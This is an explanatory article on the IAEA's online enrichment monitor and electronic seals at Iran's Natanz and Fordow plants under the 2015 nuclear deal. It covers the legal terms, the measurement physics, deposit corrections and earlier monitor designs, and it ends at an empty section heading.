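# Online enrichment monitors and electronic seals at Iran's Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants

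## What were the monitors and seals meant to check, and what did the 2015 deal allow?

In January 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, installed an online enrichment monitor (OLEM) at Natanz, Iran's largest uranium enrichment plant. The monitor sat on the plant's pipework and continuously measured the enrichment of the gas inside. The IAEA also gained permission to use electronic seals in Iran, which signal when somebody opens them. Both came with the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in return to the lifting of sanctions. The IAEA removed the monitor in June 2022 at Iran's request.

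### Uranium, centrifuges and enrichment levels

About 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the enrichment level is that share in percent. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight. It feeds uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that turns to gas at modest temperatures, into centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin at very high speed. A UF6 molecule weighs 352 atomic units if it contains uranium-238 and 349 if it contains uranium-235. The heavier molecules concentrate slightly near the spinning wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235.

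A single centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so operators connect many of them into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. Header pipes carry feed gas into one or more cascades and carry out the enriched product and the depleted remainder, known as tails. This layout helps inspectors because, even if a hall holds thousands of centrifuges, the product has to leave through a small number of pipes.

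The deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, within the low-enriched range used in power reactors. The deal's first annex, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), defines uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched. Fuel for Iran's research reactor in Tehran is just below that level, at 19.75%. Highly enriched uranium is one of the two materials used in nuclear weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), and uranium enriched to about 90% is usually called weapons-grade. Iran has enriched uranium to 5% since July 2019, to 20% since January 2021 and to 60% since April 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023).

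Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 3.67%, even though the two percentages are far apart. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant loses none of those 7, it has to remove about 810 of the heavier atoms to reach 3.67%, leaving about 190. At 20% about 35 atoms remain, at 60% about 12, and at 90% about 8. These counts are rough because real plants lose some uranium-235 in the tails. A plant that already holds 60% material has very little work left to reach 90%. A cap at a low level is therefore of little use unless someone notices quickly when the operator exceeds it.

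### Three plants and their history

Iran enriched uranium at three plants. The Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz (the main Natanz plant) is the production site. Iran tests new centrifuge models at the Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant (the pilot plant), also at Natanz. The Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (the Fordow plant) is inside a mountain near the city of Qom.

According to *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (2015), by the nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs, intelligence agencies found the half-built plant at Natanz, governments briefed the IAEA in 2002, and the IAEA's director general saw the construction in February 2003. The investigation that followed revealed two decades of concealed work. Iran then did not disclose Fordow until September 2009. It argued that it owed the IAEA no earlier notice, but the IAEA judged this position inconsistent with Iran's obligations. Iran had now hidden two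 enrichment plants, and routine inspections had uncovered neither, so the negotiators of 2015 wanted more than the ordinary inspection regime offered.

### Two kinds of obligation

That ordinary regime rests on Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 15 May 1974. Iran is required to have one as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), covers all nuclear material in Iran's peaceful activities, and its sole purpose is to verify that none of it goes into weapons. Article 26 keeps it in force for as long as Iran belongs to the treaty, and any amendment needs the consent of both sides. Its basic method is accountancy, in which inspectors check Iran's books against the material itself. Article 29 adds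 containment and surveillance, in practice mostly seals and cameras. Article 6 commits the IAEA to using instruments "at certain strategic points" as far as technology permits.

The safeguards agreement does not limit how highly Iran can enrich uranium. Iran can enrich to 20% or 60% without breaching it, as long as it declares the material and the design of the plant and lets inspectors account for the material. The 3.67% cap came only from the 2015 deal, as did the need for an instrument to check it.

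The deal's additions had a different legal status. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, divides the arrangement into three tiers. The lowest is the safeguards agreement. The middle tier is the Additional Protocol, a supplement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Iran signed one in 2003, stopped applying it in 2006 and agreed in 2015 to apply it again provisionally. The top tier consists of measures unique to the deal, which last 10 to 25 years. The monitor and the electronic seals belong to this tier. The deal's text describes Iran's undertakings as "voluntary measures", and *Iran and the IAEA* (2016), in the IAEA Bulletin, also calls the extra transparency voluntary. The IAEA was not a party to the deal. It verified Iran's commitments because the Security Council asked it to and its own board agreed.

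Although Iran's commitments under the deal were "voluntary", Iran was not free to choose from day to day which ones to follow. The Security Council endorsed the deal and urged its full implementation, and a serious breach could bring back UN sanctions. But paragraph 26 of the deal records Iran's position that new nuclear-related sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". By contrast, Iran could end its obligations under the safeguards agreement only by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

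This distinction later determined which equipment was removed, even among cameras, which were used under both agreements. Iran's list of the measures it would stop in February 2021, which the IAEA reproduced that month, included "use of modern technologies", the heading under which the deal had placed the monitor and the seals. Iran and the IAEA agreed at the same time that the safeguards agreement would continue in full. The IAEA reported on 9 June 2022 that Iran had asked that month for the removal of equipment used "beyond Iran's CSA commitments" (CSA is the comprehensive safeguards agreement). The OLEM and 27 cameras were removed. *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as saying that "forty-something" other cameras stayed.

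### What there was to verify

Under the 2015 deal, Iran was to keep its enrichment level at or below 3.67% for 15 years, hold no more than 300 kg of UF6 enriched to that level (or the equivalent in other chemical forms), and enrich uranium only at Natanz. For the same period, the Fordow plant was to have no enrichment, no enrichment research and no nuclear material. For ten years, the main Natanz plant was limited to 5,060 centrifuges of Iran's oldest type, the IR-1, in no more than 30 cascades. These periods began on 16 January 2016, which the deal calls Implementation Day, so the 15-year limits would have run until January 2031.

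These limits required two kinds of checks. The online enrichment monitor (OLEM) was meant to verify that gas leaving the permitted cascades never exceeded 3.67% enrichment. Inspectors also had to check that Iran was not using the centrifuges it had taken out of service. *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, Tariq Rauf's chapter in the SIPRI Yearbook, reports that Iran cut its operating IR-1 machines from nearly 20,000 to about 6,100. Iran did not have to destroy the surplus. It stored the machines in Hall B of the main Natanz plant, together with pipework, valves and electrical gear, and could use them only to replace failed centrifuges of the same type, one for one. Because this large stock was still usable, inspectors needed continuous assurance that it remained in storage. Seals suit this task well because a seal on a closed store shows whether anyone has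 been inside.

### Three weeks for a laboratory result

Before 2016 inspectors had no quick way to measure the enrichment level precisely. They took samples at the plant and shipped them to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria. They also wiped surfaces to collect stray particles, which give indirect evidence of what a plant has handled. In the IAEA article introducing the monitor, Massimo Aparo, then head of the agency's Iran Task Force, said that sampling and analysis could take three weeks or longer, mostly because of the shipping.

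The deal gave inspectors daily access to the Natanz buildings on request for 15 years, but even with daily sampling, each result would still take three weeks. A sample also describes only the gas in the pipe when the inspector drew it. An operator who exceeded the cap for a few days between samples would have risked detection through traces or the accounts, but not through a direct reading.

The delay mattered more because the political response was slow. Under the deal's dispute procedure, a commission of the parties had 15 days to resolve a complaint, ministers or an advisory panel had another 15, and the commission then had up to 5 more. After that, the complaining state could notify the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council decided otherwise. Without extensions, these steps add up to 65 days. Waiting three weeks for laboratory results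 would have lengthened the time between a breach and its consequences by about a third.

The OLEM, a monitor on the pipe, lets inspectors check the enrichment level on site without waiting for laboratory results. It calculates the level from a count of gamma radiation from uranium-235 and the pressure and temperature of the gas. Aparo said that the IAEA had already been planning such a tool for enrichment plants in general and had sped up the work because of the deal. Sampling continued because laboratories give more precise results, but the IAEA expected to take fewer samples and save money.

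### Paragraph 67.1, clause by clause

Two sentences in paragraph 67.1 of the deal's first annex permit the monitors and seals. An opening line gives the purpose, which is to increase "the efficiency of monitoring", and the duration, "15 years or longer". It also ties the tools to the verification measures specified in the deal. The paragraph therefore covers how to monitor, and creates no new limit on Iran and no new right to enter a building.

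Iran agrees in the first sentence to permit "on-line enrichment measurement". It does not specify how many devices the IAEA may install, in which plant, on which pipes or with what accuracy. Iran and the IAEA had to settle those details in arrangements for each facility before Implementation Day.

Paragraph 67.1 also allows electronic seals "which communicate their status within nuclear sites to IAEA inspectors". An inspector has to examine an ordinary seal in person, but these seals can transmit their status automatically. The phrase "within nuclear sites" limits that transmission to the site. An inspector in an office at Natanz could therefore learn that a seal had opened, but the clause gives no right to send the same signal to an analyst in Vienna.

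The first sentence also allows other modern technologies, provided that the IAEA has approved and certified them and that they fit internationally accepted practice. This left room for equipment that nobody had named in 2015. Iran could still object to a device that the IAEA had not yet certified, which gave it some protection against having new equipment tested at its plants.

Under the second sentence, Iran will "facilitate automated collection" of the readings from installed instruments and their "sending to IAEA working space in individual nuclear sites". Automated collection means inspectors don't have to walk around the plant to read each device. The working space is a room on the same site, which paragraph 67.2 requires Iran to provide. The Belfer Center's guide therefore concludes that the IAEA could not send the data directly to its headquarters, as it does from some other countries.

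Popular accounts often blur where the data goes. The Arms Control Association wrote in *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* (2016) that the monitors would transmit encrypted data "back to the IAEA". That is compatible with the text if "the IAEA" means its office at Natanz, but most readers will have assumed it meant Vienna. The difference matters because readings sent only to an office inside the host country reach the outside world only through inspectors with access to that office, or through another arrangement with the host.

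The paragraph also contains no rule for responding to a reading above 3.67%. Such a reading would not have triggered a penalty by itself. The IAEA would have had to report it, and governments would have had to decide whether to start the dispute procedure. The paragraph does not specify who may keep or see the stored readings if Iran stops taking part.

### Where the equipment went

The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had permitted online enrichment monitors and electronic seals and had facilitated automated collection of readings. Enrichment at the main Natanz plant, which had paused, resumed on 23 January. The deal's rules for the three plants led to quite different equipment at each.

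| Plant | What the deal allowed | Monitoring under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Main Natanz plant | Enrichment up to 3.67% with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges | One OLEM; continuous monitoring of the surplus centrifuges in Hall B |
| Pilot plant | Centrifuge tests that accumulate no enriched uranium | Inspector access, daily on request; no enrichment monitor |
| Fordow plant | 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges, with no uranium in them | Monitoring of idle centrifuges and removed equipment; no enrichment monitor |

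The inventory of everything the IAEA removed in June 2022 lists one OLEM, at the main Natanz plant, but the IAEA's February 2016 report refers to "on-line enrichment monitors" in the plural. The plural may refer to the separate measuring units that make up the system. The IAEA's two reports from early 2016 confirm that Iran allowed electronic seals but don't give their number or locations, so Hall B is only a plausible location.

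At the pilot plant, Iran had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams from its test cascades through welded pipes, so that the gas returned to its original composition and nobody could draw off either stream. Because there was no separate product to collect, there was little for an enrichment monitor to check.

Fordow had even less to measure, because Iran removed all nuclear material from the plant before Implementation Day. By then it had also stripped one of the plant's two wings of centrifuges. It kept six cascades in the other wing, two of them set aside for producing stable isotopes for uses unrelated to nuclear fuel. The surplus centrifuges went to Hall B at Natanz, while some pipework stayed at Fordow under continuous monitoring. Inspectors could visit every day to confirm that no uranium had come back. Enrichment monitors at Fordow would have made little sense, because a gamma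 detector on an empty pipe has no enrichment level to measure, and the frequent statement that the deal put them at both Natanz and Fordow is wrong.

The IAEA installed enrichment monitors at Fordow and the pilot plant only in 2023, after Iran had begun producing highly enriched uranium at both. Grossi told the IAEA's board that June that these were the first such devices at either plant. The IAEA (2023) recorded them in its report on the safeguards agreement, separately from its reporting on the deal.

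## How does the monitor work out the enrichment of gas inside a pipe?

The OLEM calculates enrichment by dividing the amount of uranium-235 in the pipe, derived from the gamma-ray count, by the total amount of uranium, derived from the gas pressure and temperature. Most of the difficulty comes from solid uranium on the inside of the pipe, which emits the same gamma rays as the gas and can make permitted gas appear to exceed the enrichment limit.

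### Counting gamma rays

Uranium-235 is radioactive, and many of its decays release a gamma ray with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy). Uranium-238 itself emits no gamma rays at that energy. The number of 186 keV gamma rays that reach a detector each second is therefore proportional to the amount of uranium-235 in front of it.

The detector that the IAEA installed at Natanz contains a sodium iodide crystal. A gamma ray that stops in the crystal produces a flash of light, which is brighter if the ray deposits more energy. Electronics turn the flashes into electrical pulses and sort them by size to produce a spectrum, a count of the gamma rays detected at each energy. Sodium iodide blurs the energies, so the 186 keV gamma rays appear as a broad hump. Germanium detectors give a much sharper spectrum, but they have to be kept cold, and older ones needed a supply of liquid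 nitrogen. Sodium iodide works at room temperature, which makes it convenient for equipment that runs unattended for months.

Smith, Jarman and colleagues set out the calculation in *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-Line Enrichment Monitor*, a 2016 paper in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*. They worked at Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge, two US government laboratories that helped to develop the OLEM, and they simulated the monitor on a computer to predict its performance. In their model, the crystal is 7.6 cm wide and 1.3 cm thick. It sits inside a collimator, a tungsten shield with an opening that lets in gamma rays mainly from a short stretch of pipe.

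The software adds up the counts in a window around 186 keV. A wider window can include another uranium-235 gamma ray, at about 144 keV, but also adds more background. The window cannot usefully extend down to the strong X-rays near 100 keV, as March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016) explain in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, an Oak Ridge report on the monitor's software. Gamma rays from uranium-235 cause other uranium atoms to emit those X-rays, so the X-ray count depends on the amount of uranium-235 multiplied by the total amount of uranium. If the gas became twice as dense, the 186 keV count would double but the X-ray count would roughly quadruple.

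### From a count to a percentage

The gamma-ray count does not give the enrichment level by itself. Gas enriched to 3% produces as many gamma rays as gas enriched to 6% at half the density, so the monitor also needs the density. A gauge supplies the pressure, and sensors on the outside of the pipe, insulated from the air of the room, supply the temperature. Smith and colleagues combine the readings in this formula:

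E = K(S − W)/ρ, with ρ ≈ cP/T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| E | Enrichment level, as a fraction | The unknown |
| S | Total count rate around 186 keV | 35 counts per second |
| W | Part of S that does not come from the gas, mostly from the wall deposit | 10 counts per second |
| K | Calibration constant that converts a count rate into a density of uranium-235 hexafluoride | 8.152 × 10⁻⁴ mg/cm³ for each count per second |
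| ρ | Density of the UF6 gas | Calculated from P and T |
| P | Gas pressure | 40 Torr, about a nineteenth of atmospheric pressure |
| T | Gas temperature | 330 kelvin (57 °C) |
| c | Constant for UF6 (its molar mass divided by the gas constant) | 5.65 mg·K/(cm³·Torr) |

The expression for ρ is the ideal gas law. UF6 departs from it by only about 0.2% at these pressures, but the paper's simulation uses a more exact equation. K depends on the pipe's width, its wall thickness and the detector's design, so each kind of installation needs its own value, found by simulation or by measuring gas of known enrichment.

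The values of S, W and P are for a case in which both the gas and the deposit contain uranium enriched to 3%. Smith and colleagues do not give a temperature for this case, so the 330 kelvin here is an assumption, taken from the middle of the 312 to 346 kelvin range they use elsewhere in the paper.

The density of the gas is 5.65 × 40 / 330, or 0.685 mg/cm³. The gas accounts for 35 − 10 = 25 counts per second, and multiplying this by K gives 0.0204 mg/cm³ of uranium-235 hexafluoride. Dividing 0.0204 by 0.685 gives 0.0298, an enrichment of about 3.0%.

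If the software ignored the deposit and attributed all 35 counts to the gas, the same steps would give 4.2%. The monitor would then report a breach of the 2015 nuclear deal's 3.67% cap even though the plant was complying.

Too large a correction causes the opposite error and could make a real breach look like compliance. Gas enriched to 4% would bring the total in this pipe to about 44 counts per second. If the software then subtracted 16 counts for the deposit instead of 10, it would report an enrichment of 3.3%.

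The result is just as sensitive to the pressure reading. A gauge that showed 50 Torr when the true pressure was 40 would lower the calculated enrichment from 3.0% to 2.4%, so it matters who controls the gauge. The design that Smith and colleagues describe allows either a dedicated IAEA sensor or a device that shares the signal from the operator's gauge. Tyler (2020) notes in *Centrifuge Sentries*, an article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, that the pressure readings generally come from instruments the operator controls. Researchers at Los Alamos were trying to remove that dependence by measuring how much the pipe stretches under pressure, a change of parts per billion. They had reached a sensitivity of about 5% and wanted 1% or better.

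### Uranium on the wall

UF6 reacts readily with water. If damp air leaks into a pipe, or moisture remains on the metal, some of the gas turns into uranyl fluoride, a solid that stays on the wall. Smith and colleagues expect most of it near valves, collars and bends, where air is most likely to get in. They cite a 1980s study of header pipes in a working centrifuge plant, where some of the pipes had been in use for about seven years. The deposits grew at about 90 micrograms per square centimetre per year in the first months and about 50 per year later. Some pipes collected uranium at least twice as fast as others, and the heaviest deposit was about 650 micrograms per square centimetre.

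The worked example assumes 1,000 micrograms of deposit, which might take fifteen years or more to build up and would form a film less than two thousandths of a millimetre thick. Even so thin a film matters because the gas has such a low density. By a rough calculation, a one-centimetre length of pipe 10 cm wide would hold about 38 mg of uranium as gas, at the example's pressure and temperature, and about 25 mg as deposit.

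The detector cannot use gamma-ray energy to distinguish the gas from the solid deposit in the pipe, because uranium-235 emits the same gamma rays in both. The IAEA also cannot measure the deposit once and keep subtracting that value, because the deposit grows, sometimes in jumps, for instance when maintenance lets air into the pipe.

### Using changes in pressure to find the deposit

The OLEM's method relies on pressure changes that already occur in many modern plants. Operators collect the product by connecting a cold, empty cylinder to the header pipe, and the gas freezes inside it. The pressure in the pipe drops sharply when the cylinder is connected and climbs again as it fills. In a case simulated by Smith and colleagues, the pressure rises from 10 to 50 Torr over ten hours, while the temperature rises from 312 to 346 kelvin. As the amount of gas in the pipe increases, the gas emits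 more gamma rays, but the number from the deposit stays the same.

Suppose 3% gas flows through the pipe of the worked example during such a filling, and the deposit contributes its steady 10 counts per second. As the filling proceeds, the gas density rises from 0.181 to 0.816 mg/cm³ and the total count rate rises from 16.7 to 40.0 counts per second. On a graph of count rate against density, the line through these two points reaches 10 counts per second at zero density. This is W, because it is the count rate the detector would register if the pipe had no gas in it.

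Real counts scatter, so the software fits a line to many points. In the simulation, it collects a gamma-ray spectrum every ten minutes and fits the line using the sixty spectra from the previous ten hours and the average pressure and temperature for each. It then applies the fitted W to the current readings and reports an enrichment level every two hours. The slope of the line is proportional to the enrichment level, so inspectors who already know the enrichment from a sample can use the slope to check K.

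The method works only if the pressure varies enough to define a line. It also assumes that the deposit, the surroundings and the enrichment level stay constant during the fit. The assumption of constant enrichment deserves some attention in a plant under suspicion. If enrichment fell while the pressure rose, the points would curve away from a straight line, the fit would overestimate W, and later readings would be too low. If enrichment rose with the pressure, the fit would underestimate W and later readings would be too high, making a false alarm more likely. A uranium cylinder parked near the detector can also distort the fit until ten hours of new data have replaced the old.

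### Other ways to correct for deposits

The simplest alternative is to use the operator's measurements. Enrichment plants regularly analyse gas samples with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. These measurements give E directly, so the IAEA could put that value into the formula and solve for W. Smith and colleagues thought this useful as an occasional check, perhaps once a year. Using it routinely would keep IAEA analysts busy with new calibrations and make the monitor depend on the operator it is meant to check.

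The OLEM software nevertheless includes a similar option. March-Leuba and colleagues describe a mode for pipes with steady pressure, in which the user supplies the background and can calculate it from a single measurement and "a declared enrichment". The calculated background is reliable only if the declaration is true. Suppose the gas in the worked example were at 4% during the calibration but the operator declared 3%. The calculation would attribute the extra counts to the deposit, giving a W of about 18 instead of 10, and the monitor would continue to report 3% for gas at 4%. The IAEA could guard against this by calibrating with a sample that its own inspectors took and its own laboratory analysed.

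Another approach is to measure the pipe twice, as the IAEA's portable Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM) did. Turning the slit in its collimator by 90 degrees changed how much of the signal came from the wall and how much from the gas, so two measurements were enough to separate the two signals. On a permanent monitor, such a collimator would have added weight and blocked many of the gamma rays from the gas, and an inspector would have had to come and turn it.

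Smith and colleagues also considered a 63 keV gamma ray from thorium-234, which forms when uranium-238 decays and has a half-life of 24 days. Gas that has spent only a few hours in the centrifuges contains hardly any thorium-234, while a deposit several months old contains about as much as its uranium-238 can sustain. A growing signal at 63 keV therefore indicates a growing deposit. But the signal measures the uranium-238 in the deposit, and W depends on the uranium-235, so inspectors would still need another method to establish the ratio at the start.

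The pressure method was chosen because it needed no extra hardware and no information from the operator except, in some installations, the pressure signal. It also updated the correction at least every few days. However, *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that deposits increase the OLEM's uncertainty over time and that expert analysts have to spend time correcting for them. The laboratory has built a possible successor that again uses two views, but without moving parts. An array of small detectors sits behind collimators of two different shapes, so the device measures gas and deposit separately and at the same time. It is about half the OLEM's size and weight. In August 2025, a team took the prototype to an IAEA centre in the United Kingdom for tests long enough to let deposits build up.

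### From liquid to gas

*Selected Nondestructive Assay Instrumentation for an International Safeguards System* (Tape, Baker and colleagues, 1979) describes a predecessor of the OLEM, a Los Alamos instrument that had measured liquid UF6 at an American enrichment plant since 1973. Liquid UF6 is easier to measure than gas because it is so dense that gamma rays from deep inside never get out. The detector therefore always receives radiation from the same thickness of uranium, and the count depends only on the enrichment level. Gas would have to be more than a metre thick to produce the same effect.

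For gas, the Los Alamos group therefore needed a separate measurement of the total uranium. It chose to shine gamma rays through the gas from a radioactive americium-241 source on the far side. Denser gas absorbs more of the rays, so the loss shows how much uranium is in their path. Tape and colleagues already expected radioactive material on the inside of the measurement chamber to be their main problem.

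Background radiation did prove to be a problem. *Development of an Enrichment Monitor for the Portsmouth GCEP* (Strittmatter, Stovall and Sprinkle, 1983) reports that a prototype at Oak Ridge picked up so much stray radiation from decay products of uranium-238 that the developers replaced its sodium iodide detector with a germanium one. In the version they designed for the gas centrifuge enrichment plant (GCEP) at Portsmouth, Ohio, pumps were to draw gas from the plant's pipes and compress it into a heated chamber in a separate building for inspectors, where an automatic system would top up the detector's liquid nitrogen. The OLEM needs none of this and clamps onto an existing pipe.

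### Why the previous monitor could not have checked a 3.67% cap

The IAEA's first permanent monitor for centrifuge plants was the Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), developed under a British support programme for the agency. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues, 1994) describes it from the perspective of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that hosted the trials. A four-detector prototype was installed on pipes at Capenhurst in England in 1989. A version with eight detectors, one for each of eight cascades, followed in July 1992. Urenco also sponsored a short test at Almelo in the Netherlands, on a pipe that carried the output of several cascades.

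CEMO counted the same 186 keV gamma rays as the OLEM. It measured the gas pressure with a cadmium-109 source, which sent 22 keV X-rays through the pipe, where the gas weakened them. Its formula, E = γK/p, has the same form as the OLEM's, where γ is the uranium-235 signal and p is the pressure. Deposits interfered here too, because they emit gamma rays and absorb X-rays. On one Capenhurst cascade, the signal from the deposit was more than twice that from the gas, and the developers had to adjust the calibration.

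CEMO had a much easier task than the OLEM because it only had to confirm, yes or no, that a plant was making low-enriched uranium. Baker and colleagues considered its measurements extremely accurate under normal conditions, but *New generation enrichment monitoring technology for gas centrifuge enrichment plants* (2008), from Los Alamos, describes it as able to distinguish uranium enriched to about 4% from uranium enriched above 20%. A monitor that raises the alarm only at 20% would have been no use for checking the cap in the 2015 deal, because Iran could have enriched to 5%, 10% or 15% and the result would still have been "low-enriched".

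The radioactive source was also a burden on the inspectors, who had to replace it from time to time and recalibrate the instrument because cadmium-109 loses half its strength in 1.27 years. Urenco, as an operator, could fairly say that the plant only had to provide CEMO with a reliable power supply and a little space.

The two monitors also sat at different points in the plant. CEMO was normally on the outlet of a single cascade, where the pressure is only a few Torr. The OLEM's designers placed it further along, on a header pipe shared by a group of cascades, after a pump has raised the pressure to around 40 Torr. At 4 Torr, the gas in the worked example would yield only 2.5 counts per second, compared with 10 from the deposit, and a small error in W would cause a large error in the result. The new position also requires fewer detectors. Smith and colleagues consider a plant with six to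 ten groups of about ten cascades, where monitoring each cascade's product would take 60 to 100 detectors and monitoring the header pipes would take six to ten. Operators also objected less to pressure measurements on the header pipes, since pressures closer to the centrifuges reveal more about their design. However, a monitor on a header pipe measures a blend of gas from the whole group. Younkin, March-Leuba and Garner acknowledge in *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring* that it would not directly detect a cascade that the operator had cut off from its group.

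### The step to the OLEM

Los Alamos also designed the Advanced Enrichment Monitor, which came after CEMO and before the OLEM. The doctoral thesis *From the Lab to the Real World* (Lombardi, 2012) describes two ways it could find the total uranium. One version sent X-rays through the pipe from an electrical X-ray tube, which does not decay as cadmium does, although its output can drift. The other used a pressure reading instead. After Los Alamos tested the monitor at Capenhurst, *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* concluded that it could detect highly enriched uranium at potentially much lower cost than CEMO, but that it needed much more work to become a production instrument.

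The OLEM uses a pressure gauge rather than an X-ray beam. A gauge is cheap and stable, but its reading may come from the operator. With an X-ray beam, inspectors could measure the gas themselves without relying on anyone's pressure reading, but they would have to maintain the X-ray tube and keep its output steady.

The IAEA began developing OLEM prototypes in 2011 with American support. Oak Ridge led the project and Los Alamos contributed its experience from working plants. James Ely, a physicist on leave from Pacific Northwest, headed the IAEA team that turned the Oak Ridge prototype into a small production series and helped install it. The project took less than five years from start to installation at Natanz.

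### What is public about the pipes at Natanz

The worked example comes from a model of a large commercial plant, not from measurements in Iran. Smith and colleagues modelled an aluminium pipe about 10 cm wide and chose pressures typical of such plants. Their design case has a capacity of several thousand tonnes of separative work (the industry's measure of enrichment effort) a year. An IR-1 centrifuge does roughly one kilogram a year, so the 5,060 machines that the 2015 deal allowed at the main Natanz plant had a combined capacity of about five tonnes a year.

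According to the IAEA, the Natanz monitor sits on pipes that carry gas out of the cascades and has a sodium iodide detector, pressure and temperature sensors, and no radioactive source. The IAEA's description does not give the pipe's diameter or material, the gas pressure, whose pressure gauge the monitor used, or how the software corrected for deposits, and these details appear not to be public. As of 2014, the plant's Production Hall A was designed for 144 cascades in eight units of 18, according to Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The 30 cascades that the deal permitted would have filled less than two units, which may be why a single OLEM was enough.

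The Oak Ridge report by March-Leuba and colleagues contains calibration constants for a 1.5-inch stainless steel pipe, roughly 4 cm wide on the inside, but it does not name a plant. Its revised edition dates from January 2016, the month the IAEA's monitor began operating in Iran, but the measurements behind it date from August 2014, almost a year before the deal. The report may be linked to Natanz, but the matching dates are not evidence that it is.

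The Oak Ridge figures show how much the pipe affects the count rate. The value of K for the steel pipe is about 3.6 times the value in the worked example, so the same gas would produce about 7 counts per second instead of 25. The comparison is rough because the two reports use slightly different energy windows. Deposits are also a bigger problem in a narrow pipe, because halving the diameter cuts the amount of gas to a quarter but the wall area only to half. Baker and colleagues had seen this at Urenco, where the wider pipes of newer plants improved the ratio of gas signal to deposit signal.

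The plant's history could also have mattered. A deposit keeps the enrichment level of the gas that formed it, and the main Natanz plant had enriched uranium to as much as 5% before the deal. If the IAEA mounted the OLEM on an old pipe, the deposit inside would have contained more uranium-235 than the same amount of deposit from gas at 3.67%. The pressure method still works in this case because it measures the deposit's radiation directly, without assuming its composition. But if the pressure at Natanz hardly varied, the inspectors would have had to find W another way, most plausibly from their own samples.

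## How does an electronic seal show that something has been opened?

An electronic seal sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre, which an inspector threads through the latches or bolts of whatever must stay shut. If somebody opens the loop, the pulses stop arriving and the seal records the date and time. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, these seals suited places that the online enrichment monitor (OLEM) did not cover, such as the store of surplus centrifuges.

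### Evidence of entry

The IAEA's seals give no physical protection and were never meant to, as the agency notes in *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), a guide to its instruments. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts how Iranian workers openly removed IAEA seals from one nuclear site in August 2005 and from Natanz in January 2006. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and sent the case to the UN Security Council the following February. The broken seals contributed to those decisions, as did Iran's earlier concealment.

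It is harder to catch someone who secretly opens a container and closes it again before the next inspection. A seal can reveal this only if nobody can open and reclose the seal itself without leaving a trace. It also needs an identity that nobody can copy. Otherwise, an intruder could break the seal and attach a duplicate.

The IAEA uses the term "sealing system" for the seal, the container and the wire or fibre that holds the container shut. Inspectors have to examine all three, because someone could cut into the container without disturbing the seal.

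### From metal caps to electronics

In its first decade, the IAEA borrowed a seal from the US tax authorities. Richter (2008) writes in *Containment and Surveillance* that its use dates to the autumn of 1966 and that Brookhaven, a US national laboratory, later strengthened it with solder. The modern version is a coin-sized copper and brass cap. An inspector loops a wire through the container's fastening, puts the ends into the base and snaps the cap on.

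The inside of each cap has its own random scratches and smears of solder, which the IAEA photographs before use. Inspectors remove a seal by cutting its wire, then take the cap to Vienna, where staff compare the inside with the photograph. The seal is cheap and needs no battery, and the IAEA was checking about 20,000 a year in 2011. But inspectors learn whether a cap is genuine only after it reaches Vienna, and a broken wire does not show when somebody broke it.

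Inspectors can check the COBRA seal on site. It replaces the wire with a bundle of plastic fibres, whose ends form a random pattern inside the seal's body. An inspector shines light into the fibres, photographs the pattern and compares it with a picture from the day of installation. A later version also has reflective particles scattered through the plastic, which are as hard to reproduce as the fibre pattern.

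Electronic seals also record when they are opened. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, adopted the first one, VACOSS, after 1990. The research centre at Jülich in Germany had developed it from a late-1970s design. Its successor, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), entered service in 2006.

| | Metal cap seal | COBRA seal | EOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Metal wire | Bundle of plastic fibres | Single thin optical fibre |
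| Source of its identity | Scratches and solder inside the cap | Random pattern of fibre ends | Secret digital keys |
| Place of checking | IAEA headquarters | On site, by photograph | On site with a reader, or over a network |
| Record of when it was opened | No | No | Yes |
| Use after opening | None; inspectors attach a new one | None; inspectors attach a new one | The same seal closes again |
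| Power | None | None | Batteries or an external supply |

A reusable seal suits a storage area that people sometimes need to enter. At Hall B of the main Natanz plant, each permitted entry to fetch a replacement centrifuge would have used up a single-use metal cap seal. An electronic seal could stay in place and record when the entry began and ended.

### Inside the EOSS

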